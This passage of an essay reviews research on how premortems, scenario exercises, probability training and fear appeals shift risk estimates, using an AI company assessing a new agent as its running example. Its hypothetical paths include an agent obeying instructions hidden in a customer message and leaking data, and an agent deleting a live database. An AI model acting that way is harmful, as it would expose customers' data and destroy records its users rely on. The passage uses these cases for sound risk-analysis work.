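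The eight employees' first estimate may therefore have been too high already, because the question named serious harm as the outcome. The inflation is probably much smaller than it was for the students, though, who had to guess how a crowd would divide among the dozens of responses a word can prompt. The employees know the system and face only two outcomes, harm and no harm. Koriat and colleagues also found that the inflation persisted despite attempts to make people consider alternatives, so the remedy that worked for Hirt and Markman may not work everywhere.

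### Longer stories and longer lists

A scenario workshop goes further than a premortem by turning a general event into a detailed one. Adding a detail cannot make the event more likely, because two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. People who judge the detailed version more likely than the general one commit the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. 85% of the students surveyed judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". A common objection is that they may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

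In their experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982, each forecaster saw only one version of the event, so that objection does not apply. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second group thus gave a more demanding event more than three times the probability.

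Students made the same error about a natural disaster. On average, they estimated a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year, and a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes the story easier to believe, but it also excludes every flood with a different cause.

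Most risk scenarios at an AI company have this structure. The earlier chain from an ambiguous instruction to a hospital's lost patient records has four steps. If each had a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have a probability of about 6%. A reader who finds each step believable may well estimate a much higher probability. Like the forecasters, a manager who sees only the full scenario has no simpler version to compare it with, so the estimate doesn't look wrong.

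A group can also inflate its estimate by splitting the disaster into specific kinds and judging each one separately. This increase in total judged probability is called the unpacking effect. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the probabilities of different causes of death in the United States. Natural causes received an average of 58%, but when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Unnatural causes received 32%, but accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. In total, the two general categories came to 90% and the six specific ones to 126%.

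Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge probability by comparing the support, or strength of evidence, that they can find for each hypothesis:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for hypothesis A and s(B) is the support for its rival. If someone splits A into A₁ and A₂, the parts usually have more support between them than A had on its own:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

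One reason is that a specific case reminds people of evidence they had overlooked. Another is that it makes familiar evidence more salient.

The formula shows how an exercise could move a group's estimate from 4% to 9%. Suppose the employees begin with 4 units of support for serious harm and 96 for no serious harm, which gives 4%. The leader then asks them to consider data theft, destructive errors, long outages and any other serious harm. They find 3, 3, 2 and 1.5 units of support for these, a total of 9.5. Nobody has divided "no serious harm" into cases, so its support is still 96. The new estimate is 9.5/(9.5 + 96), or 9%. If they had also divided up the safe outcomes, and this had raised support for them in the same proportion, the estimate would have stayed at 4%.

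Part of such a rise can be justified. If the list reminds the employees that nobody ever narrowed the agent's permissions, their first estimate left out something important. The unpacking effect shows that the wording of a question affects the answer, and that listing only dangers pushes the estimate up. By itself, it can't show whether the general or the detailed question produced the better answer.

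Leaving a possible cause off a list can make it seem less likely. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. The full version had branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, plus one for "all other problems". People assigned about 8% of failures to that last branch. The researchers then removed several major branches for another group. Based on the answers to the full version, "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to about 14%. Experienced mechanics also assigned far too few failures to "all other problems", although they must have known about ignition faults without seeing them in the diagram.

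A premortem list could have the same effect once employees base their estimates on it. If the eight employees list six kinds of data leak and nobody thinks of the agent placing fraudulent orders, fraud falls under an "anything else" line that will probably get too little weight. Their total could still be too high, because they have split the data leaks so finely. The two errors might cancel out in the total, but the company would still spend too much on preventing leaks and too little on preventing fraud.

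### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Consultants had been selling these exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. They asked clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about how the world might reach each one. Tetlock had experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

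The Canadian stories became more specific as they went along. Quebec secedes, then the isolated Maritime provinces cling to Ontario while Alberta looks towards the United States. According to Econlib, an economics site, the experts' probabilities for the possible futures added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock attributed this to the stories being vivid and plausible, and to people finding it increasingly hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

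The exercise affected some participants more than others. Tetlock distinguished between "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but the scenarios inflated their probabilities more. The effect was also greater for specialists than for well-informed people from other fields, and greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. Adding detail to the scenarios increased it too. The hedgehogs' habit of dismissing unlikely stories protected them, while a fox who knew Canada well could presumably think of a believable way for almost anything to happen there.

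LeCompte reports that when experts were shown that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their forecasts from before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the relative weights they had given the scenarios during it. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying united and a 20% chance of breaking up, but after the exercise gives 78% and 80%, which add up to 158%. Dividing both by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, at about 49% and 51%. The probability of a break-up is now about two and a half times the original 20%, even though the expert may have learned nothing new about Canada.

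The exercises' effect on forecast accuracy is less clear. Econlib concludes that they made forecasts less accurate, because participants raised their probabilities for events that never happened. LeCompte describes the evidence as limited, which seems the fairer reading. Tetlock had only two countries, and an exercise that makes people expect change will seem to reduce accuracy wherever little changes. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have seemed to improve it. The incoherence is firmer evidence against the exercises, because probabilities that add up to 158% would be wrong whatever happened.

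People who attend risk workshops at AI companies probably resemble the group that Tetlock found most susceptible. They are specialists, their employer asks them to keep an open mind, and most of the scenarios involve change. Inflated estimates may also be harder to detect in a workshop that covers only disasters. Tetlock could detect them because he asked for probabilities that should have added up to 100%. If a company asks eight people only for the chance of serious harm, it can't tell whether each person's probabilities for all the possible outcomes would add up to 100% or 158%.

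### Disregarding one's own bad scenarios

Imagining trouble does not always make people expect it. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked students to choose a school assignment due within three weeks and write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete it. In the worst-case accounts, the students finished on average about 18 hours after the deadline. But the same students predicted that they would actually finish 1.4 days before it, on average, which was not significantly different from the predictions of those who wrote the other accounts. The 75 students the researchers could follow up finished, on average, almost exactly at the deadline, and two-thirds finished later than they had predicted.

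The students might have ignored the worst cases because those cases were far-fetched, so the next experiments changed the instructions. In one, students wrote three different accounts and were not told to make any of them pessimistic. Only the first account, usually an optimistic one, helped explain their final predictions. In another, writing the worst case before the best case made no difference either. In both experiments the more pessimistic accounts gave more accurate completion dates, so many students had written a better forecast and then disregarded it.

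Newby-Clark and colleagues then asked 98 students to write about completing their tax returns. They told some to write a plausible pessimistic story and others an implausible one, but plausibility made no significant difference to when these students expected to finish. The researchers next gave each story to another student and asked when its writer had sent in the return. These readers knew the writer had been told to be optimistic or pessimistic, but the stories still swayed them. Their average prediction was 21.6 days before the deadline for optimistic stories and 6.4 days before it for pessimistic ones.

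The observers took the pessimistic stories too seriously. The researchers could obtain completion dates for only some of the writers. Those writers had finished about 13 days before the deadline, but observers who had read a pessimistic story predicted they would finish about 6 days before it. Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers ignored bad scenarios because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacle. Carroll's students may have wanted a particular candidate to win, but they had little control over the election. The observers also knew less than the writers about the writers' habits and plans, which may explain some of the difference.

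The engineers responsible for the agent at the AI company are in a similar position to the writers. They want the launch to succeed and expect to be able to fix whatever goes wrong. A risk reviewer who reads their worst-case scenarios is more like an observer. The exercise might leave the engineers' estimates unchanged and push the reviewer's too high, and these errors might not show in the group's median.

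Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to group tasks or to tasks without deadlines. The premortem studies also suggest that people do not always ignore bad scenarios about themselves. Participants in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments lost confidence in their own goals. They may have responded differently from the students with assignments because a premortem presents the failure as certain, or because lowering one's confidence is easier than giving up a planned date. The trial lawyers, whose average confidence did not change, were more like the students.

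### When the shift improves an estimate

The agent will either cause serious harm or not, so a drop of five percentage points in confidence that it will be safe is the same as a rise of five points in the estimated chance of harm. Researchers who study overconfident planners count this shift as a success, while those who study scenarios count it as a bias, though both are probably looking at the process that Koehler described. Whether the shift makes an estimate more accurate depends on where the estimate started.

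Take three groups facing a true risk of 9%, and suppose that an exercise raises each group's estimate by five points:

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 5 points too low | None |
| 9% | 14% | None | 5 points too high |
| 15% | 20% | 6 points too high | 11 points too high |

If the true rate is q and the group's estimate is p, the expected Brier score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). The exercise can change only p, so it improves the expected score when the new estimate is closer to q than the old one was. If a group moves from 4% to 9%, the exercise helps when the true rate is above the midpoint of 6.5% and does harm when it is below.

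The rule treats the exercise as something that only raises estimates. An exercise that gave people real insight would raise some estimates and lower others. If employees considered a deletion scenario and remembered that a person already has to approve every deletion, they should become less worried about it. A company can distinguish real insight from a general increase in estimates only if it asks about more than one launch or kind of harm.

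Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, came close to testing this. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. It taught them to make an initial estimate and test it by asking whether they would rather bet on their answer or on a wheel with the same stated chance of winning. They then did a version of Klein's premortem, in which they assumed their answer was wrong and explained why. Finally, they adjusted their estimates using feedback on earlier tests.

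Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. For some, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. For others, they judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true and said how confident they were. The analysts were overconfident about the ranges, which contained the true figure far less than 90% of the time. On the true-or-false questions they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both kinds of question.

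The course made them less confident in both their ranges and their true-or-false answers. Their ranges became better calibrated, but they became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Their accuracy on those questions fell from 80% to 76%, which could be due to chance. Because their underconfidence grew despite this fall, their stated confidence must have dropped by more than four percentage points.

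Across both tasks, the analysts' average confidence was 21 percentage points too high before the course and one point too high afterwards. The second figure is small because opposite errors on the two tasks nearly cancelled out. After the course, the analysts' confidence was still at least 14 points too high for their ranges, but it was too low for the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only the ranges, and harmful if they had tested only the true-or-false questions.

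Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence. Better awareness of their own accuracy should have made the analysts more confident where they had been underconfident. Those who improved most on one task should also have improved on the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no significant correlation between the improvements.

This fits the argument about starting errors well, but it doesn't prove that the premortem was responsible. The course also taught other techniques and repeatedly warned the analysts about overconfidence, and there was no comparison group of untrained analysts. Estimating city populations is also very different from estimating the chance of an AI disaster, because the population questions already have answers and the analysts received feedback on similar questions within minutes. Employees estimating the chance of a disaster wouldn't get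 that feedback, so they would have even less opportunity to notice that they had overcorrected.

Research on other professions gives conflicting hints about which way employees of AI companies tend to err before an exercise. The trial lawyers were too confident of success, but Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence. Underconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 50%, so they overestimate the chance of an unlikely disaster. LeCompte reports that people in Tetlock's research also generally overestimated the chances of rare events, and that experts did so more than well-informed amateurs.

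People at the same company may also start with different errors. The engineers who built the agent might put the risk at 2%, while colleagues who study AI disasters all day might put it at 20%. If the true figure is 9%, an exercise that adds five points to everyone's estimate moves the engineers closer to it, at 7%, and their colleagues further from it, at 25%.

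## Turning scenarios into probability estimates

A premortem or scenario workshop produces descriptions of disasters, but the group still has to estimate how likely serious harm is. A fixed procedure can't guarantee a good estimate, but it makes people write down their reasons for it. They can then check whether their estimate rose because they found a new danger or only because they had spent an hour imagining disasters.

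### From scenarios to a number

Before anyone describes a disaster, each of the eight employees privately writes down the chance that the agent will cause serious harm. Without this record, the company couldn't tell how much the exercise had changed anyone's estimate.

The estimates are comparable only if everyone answers the same question. A good example of a precise question, from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), is whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The wording covers the different ways the event could happen and sets a deadline. Without a deadline, two employees who agree completely about the agent could give very different estimates because they had different periods in mind. If the agent's risk is constant, a 9% chance of harm in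 six months amounts to a 17% chance in a year.

The group then looks for a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in similar cases. The rate depends on which cases count as similar. *Developing expert political judgment* gives the example of the American intelligence agencies, which judged before the 2003 invasion that Iraq very probably had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, counting one suspected case. About 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East the share was about 17%. The highest of these figures is about four times the lowest, but any of them would have given the agencies a reason to question an estimate close to certainty.

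Suppose the AI company has already launched 20 similar agents and none caused serious harm. Estimating the risk at zero would be unreasonable, so the employees could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary harmful launch and one imaginary harmless launch to the record. This gives a risk of 1/22, or about 4.5%, for the next launch. But 20 launches are too few to tell whether the true risk is 4% or 9%. The chance of 20 harmless launches would be 44% if the risk were 4% per launch, and 15% if it were 9%.

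Some evidence suggests that looking for comparable cases makes forecasts more accurate. In the fourth year of the tournaments that *Developing expert political judgment* covers, trained forecasters marked which of ten recommended principles they had used to explain a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy. But the forecasters chose when to use this principle, and they may have done so mainly on questions with good statistics, which are easier to forecast anyway.

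The employees can now break their scenarios into steps. For each step, they estimate the chance that it happens if the earlier ones have happened, and they multiply the results. Suppose they do this for two paths to serious harm:

| Path | Start | Agent's action | Failure of safeguards | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | A customer hides instructions in a message: 0.30 | The agent follows them: 0.20 | Nobody stops the leak in time: 0.25 | 1.5% |
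| Destructive error | A colleague gives an ambiguous instruction about a live database: 0.10 | The agent deletes the database: 0.40 | Backups fail to prevent serious harm: 0.25 | 1.0% |

The probability that at least one of the two paths occurs is 2.5% if they never occur together, and about the same if they are independent (1 − (0.985 × 0.990)).

Multiplying the chances protects employees from the conjunction fallacy, but it also magnifies errors in the same direction. Doubling each chance on the data-theft path raises the result from 1.5% to 12%, and halving each one lowers it to 0.2%. An employee could easily be wrong by a factor of two about how often customers will try to trick the agent. An employee who is generally too trusting or too suspicious might make the same error at every step, so the company should look at the whole range as well as the 1.5%.

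The employees' direct estimate after the exercise was 9%. The two named paths account for 2.5 points, which leaves 6.5 points for causes that nobody named. That may be reasonable, because the agent is new and people tend to underrate causes that are missing from a list. But the gap might also come from alarm caused by the exercise, or the estimates for the steps might be too low. The employees can't tell from the calculation which explanation is right, but they can use it to ask themselves whether they believe that unlisted causes are more than twice as likely to produce serious harm as both listed paths together.

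A record of what earlier lists missed would help them answer. At the Savannah River nuclear site, about 26% of the risks on formal registers came from reviews after the premortem. If the employees' list misses the same share of the total probability, they should reserve only 0.9 percentage points for unnamed causes, making the total about 3.4%. This estimate is a rough starting point at best, because it treats all risks as equally likely and leaves out those the later reviews also missed.

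The probabilities must add up to 100%, here 2.5% for the named paths, 6.5% for unnamed causes and 91% for no serious harm. The total can't reveal errors if employees get the last figure by subtraction, so the leader could ask half of them for the chance of harm and the other half for the chance of six months without it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes a similar check with national security officials. Across 280 questions, different officials judged each statement and its opposite, and the average probabilities for the two added up to 110%. With only four employees in each half, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but it would still be worth discussing.

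Finally, each employee makes a new private estimate, with separate figures for the named paths and the reserve. Anyone whose estimate rose, for example from 4% to 9%, then has to explain the increase. One employee might have learned that nobody ever tested the backups, while another might only feel more worried.

### Tests of scenario and probability training

The tournament also tested whether people can learn to forecast with scenarios. At the start of the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned participants to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to look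 for comparison cases, average the available estimates, extend past trends and watch for overconfidence.

People with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better) of participants who worked alone, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
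|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The gains from both courses are modest, but the training took only 45 minutes. The evidence that training helped is stronger than the evidence that one course was better than the other. *Developing expert political judgment* reports first-year results for a smaller sample of people who had each answered more than 30 questions. In that sample, both trained groups averaged 0.38, against 0.42 for the untrained group.

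The organisers merged the two courses in the second year and later added material on politics, so the follow-up doesn't show which course was better. But the benefit of training recurred each year. Trained participants had an average score, where lower is better, of 0.34 against 0.39 for untrained participants in the second year, 0.32 against 0.34 in the third and 0.35 against 0.38 in the fourth.

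These results are compatible with Tetlock's finding that scenario exercises made experts' probabilities add up to far more than 100%. The scenario course warned people about that error and taught them to handle scenarios critically, whereas Tetlock's experts mainly had to write them. An AI company that holds a scenario workshop without such instruction can't expect the benefit that the course produced.

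The tournament questions were also much easier to learn from than AI disasters. They stayed open for an average of 102 days, many concerned familiar kinds of events, and participants saw their scores. One first-year question, closer to the company's problem, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

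Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people who worked alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned the same scores. The teams' method was probably still sound, because a single event is a poor test of a probability.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* tests a much shorter kind of training. At the start of a survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been, while 643 others did not. The officials who read this averaged 0.548 on the 0-to-2 scale, and the others averaged 0.582. The improvement is clear, but both groups would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.500.

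About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities. This helped because statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. The paper therefore advises officials to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%. An AI company that followed this advice could badly overestimate the risk of a catastrophe. It would raise an estimate of 9% to near 40% without comparable evidence that its low estimates are too low. The officials' statements were true fairly often, whereas a catastrophe may have a probability of 1% or less. A company would do better to teach its staff to use base rates than to distrust extreme probabilities in general.

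### Asking other people to price the scenarios

Besides training people to estimate differently, a company can change who does the estimating. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters price them. The proposal builds on an American government programme in which insurers receive a detailed description of an imaginary terrorist attack and estimate what it would cost them. One version described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

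Under the proposal, the writers describe in detail how an AI disaster unfolds. The underwriters then estimate how likely it is to happen within a set period and the losses it would cause, and they update these estimates as real events occur. The organisation in charge combines and publishes the results, and the writers start on another scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model that draws on insurance. In its simplest form, disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss. If N(t) disasters have happened by time t, and disaster i costs Zᵢ, the total loss is:

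X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If one kind of disaster happens λ times a year and costs ξ each time, on average, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. A failure with a rate of 0.02 a year and an average cost of $10 million would therefore add $200,000 to the expected annual loss. The fuller version of the model also includes gradual changes in risk and random fluctuations.

The model sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss from a disaster is finite, and that a disaster can move from unimagined to imagined, or from imagined to observed, but never back. The second assumption requires perfect memory and requires writers to record every scenario in enough detail for others to price it. Perfect memory is the least realistic of these assumptions for an AI company,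 because the people who thought of a failure may leave and take the details with them.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from the model that the writers and the underwriters should stay independent. In the model, the writers add to the set of imagined disasters, and the underwriters supply λ and ξ for each one. If the same people did both jobs, errors in one could cause errors in the other. Someone who had spent a week writing a scenario might give it too high a probability, and someone who expected to assign a tiny probability might not write the scenario at all.

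The eight employees could try a small version in which four write the scenario and four estimate its probability. Those four could still take the story too seriously, as people who only read the pessimistic stories did in the tax-return experiment. The estimators should therefore see the base rate and the existing safeguards before they read the scenario.

The estimators should assign a probability to the whole class of events that a scenario represents, such as any theft of customer data through instructions hidden in a message, rather than to a particular customer tricking the agent on a particular day. Wright and Goodwin point out in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that any fully detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of happening exactly as written.

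Carpenter and colleagues also find that, in the model, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. This is a mathematical result, and it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. A field test would have separate groups price real AI risks with and without the process, and then compare their estimates with what happened. In principle, the process has an obvious advantage, because an estimate based only on past events leaves out every new kind of disaster. But the model can't be used to determine whether underwriters can put useful numbers on the new kinds.

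### A larger version of the calculation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use much the same arithmetic as the eight employees, but with outside experts and far more scenarios. They have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks by people who use language models. They begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which can produce 560 combinations, and select a smaller set that is plausible and represents the most important risks. They then break each scenario into four quantities:

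expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $1 million in damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $8 million. Estimating each quantity separately shows where the increase comes from and which defence might reduce it.

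Murray and colleagues first estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, relying on base rates and incident reports. They then choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that resembles what the attackers would need to do. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. They repeat this for about five difficulty levels, so the company can look up the risk when it tests a new model.

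The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then can revise them. For each quantity they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total loss each time. This gives a spread of possible losses, which is more informative than a single number when small errors multiply, as they do on the data-theft path.

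A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, and its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. This approach can provide a second set of estimates with little expert time, but the model could make the same mistakes as the human experts.

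To check whether reviewers would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to assess twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert challenged all three. This is encouraging, since a tired or deferential reviewer might have accepted them. But a reviewer who notices only half of all false estimates would still catch all three one time in eight. The test also can't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate, because it only checked whether the expert could spot deliberate errors.

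An AI company could easily run a larger version by altering a few of its employees' step estimates, sending the full set to several reviewers, and counting how many of the altered estimates they challenge. It should also count how many unaltered estimates they challenge, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every altered one.

The method's treatment of unnamed causes is less reassuring. Models of this type normally include a "leak", a probability that the harm happens by a route outside the model. For the employees' two paths, the formula would be:

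P(harm) = 1 − (1 − leak)(1 − 0.015)(1 − 0.010)

With a leak of 6.7%, the estimate matches the employees' 9%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios don't cover every route, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity, which here would give 2.5%. They also say that their scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack, but argue that new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That may be right for cybercrime, which has a long history, but it is harder to defend for a new AI agent. A company that copied the method should make its own estimate of the leak, even a very rough one.

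More detail won't necessarily solve this problem. Murray and colleagues note that smaller steps are often easier to estimate but can exclude routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgment. If the employees replace "the agent leaks customer data" with five steps involving a hidden instruction in an email, they leave out leaks caused by instructions hidden in a web page. They should split a step only when the parts are easier to estimate and still cover everything the original step was meant to include.

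Some of the method's predictions can be tested before a disaster happens. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before experiments that compare how well people carry out cyberattack tasks with and without AI. If experts expect a model to double the success rate at one step and the success rate doesn't change, they know which estimate to revise. Such experiments would test only part of the calculation, but they would give the experts some of the feedback they otherwise lack.

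### The case against numbers

Wright and Goodwin doubt that probabilities are much use for unprecedented events. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon find out whether it rained, but nobody can check an estimate for a new kind of disaster that way. They also warn that people may give such an event a probability close to zero and then stop preparing for it. An employee who multiplies the probabilities of enough steps can get a reassuringly low figure for almost any event.

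Wright and Goodwin favour scenario planning, in which a group describes several very different futures and checks how well its plans would work in each. An AI company could ask whether its staff could stop an agent in time if a customer attacked the agent, if the agent misread an instruction, or if the monitoring system failed. A cheap safeguard that helps in all three cases is worth adopting however likely each one is. But Wright and Goodwin admit that building scenarios can also make people too confident that they know what will happen, so leaving out probabilities does not remove overconfidence.

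A company that leaves out probability estimates still makes decisions that imply them. If approvals are worth paying for at any risk above 5%, a company that decides they cost too much is acting as though the risk were 5% or lower. Using words instead of percentages has its own problems. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, some officials answered in phrases, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

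Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues make a related objection in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They argue that probabilities direct attention to what people already know, while surprises come from what they don't know. Scenario planners often ask for "plausible" extremes, hoping to get past this limit, and the researchers tested whether that word makes a difference.

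In one study, 264 people with university degrees, recruited online, saw diagrams of what could drive British house prices and English COVID-19 deaths, along with a recent figure, such as a median house price of £264,244. Each person then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For COVID-19 deaths, the gap was also widest for "surprising", but "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly.

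The experiment supports a change of wording, but it is weak evidence against using probabilities. All the participants gave numbers, so it could not show whether people think more broadly without them. Derbyshire and colleagues also did not score the answers for accuracy, and a wider range is an improvement only if the narrower one was too narrow. The participants were non-specialists who worked alone for about 20 minutes, so experts in a workshop might respond differently.

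An AI company can use the wording and still ask for estimates. The leader could ask each employee to name a harm that would surprise them, and add the answers to the list before asking for probabilities. This might move some causes out of the reserve. That would help because nobody can write a safeguard against 6.5 points of unnamed risk, and because, as Derbyshire and colleagues point out, an "other" category doesn't by itself prevent anyone from being surprised.

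They also recommend stating how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. The eight employees should therefore tell the managers who decide on the launch that 2.5 of the 9 percentage points come from two paths the employees can describe, that the chance of one path could be anywhere from 0.2% to 12%, and that the other 6.5 points are a guess about what the employees failed to imagine.

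## Fear and worst-case thinking among participants

An exercise can also raise an estimate by frightening people. The experiments on imagination dealt mostly with elections, football seasons and word pairs, which few people find alarming. But a catastrophe exercise may be alarming on purpose, as the announcement of failure at Savannah River was. A story about a hospital losing its patient records could also frighten people unintentionally.

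Leaders who frighten a team usually hope to make it more careful, and health campaigners hope to do the same with the public. Research on frightening messages therefore mostly measures whether people do what the message recommends, or intend to. The eight employees, however, have to judge how likely the agent is to cause serious harm, and a frightening message could make them more careful while making their estimate less accurate.

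### Threats with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat so that people will act against it. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail. Earlier theories could explain why more frightening messages worked better in some experiments, but not why extra fear stopped helping or made people do the opposite in others.

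In the model, people who receive such a message first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small, but if it seems large, they become afraid and consider efficacy, meaning whether a protective action works and whether they can take it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how people then try to control the danger by taking a workable action or, if they see none, control their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the risk.

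Suppose the exercise leader describes the agent wiping a hospital's records. If employees know they can require a person to approve every deletion, the model predicts they will ask for this safeguard. If they believe management has already fixed the launch date and the agent's permissions, some may call the scenario science fiction or stop coming to the sessions. An employee who copes by denying the danger might even lower their risk estimate from 4% to 2%, so a lower estimate after an exercise doesn't always mean that someone found the safeguards convincing.

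Researchers disagree about how often fear appeals backfire. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that they can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Tannenbaum, Albarracín and colleagues (2015) found no sign of backfiring in a meta-analysis of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people in experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín says there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals have undesirable results.

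The average effect of the frightening messages on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations. This means a random person who saw the message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those without one, for which the model predicts a much worse result.

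Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had already objected that most experiments cannot test the model. A proper test has to vary threat and efficacy independently and measure behaviour as well as intentions, which are easier to change. They found only six studies that met these conditions. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71).

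These results may be compatible, because a message that doesn't mention efficacy doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. Smokers, for example, know that quitting is possible even if a poster doesn't say so. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure of 0.21 may therefore come largely from people who already knew a remedy. Peters and colleagues looked at people who had been given reason to doubt the remedy, but six studies are limited evidence for a general rule. Still, those studies may be the better guide for employees who have just heard about a new way for an AI agent to fail, since they are less likely than smokers to know what would prevent the harm.

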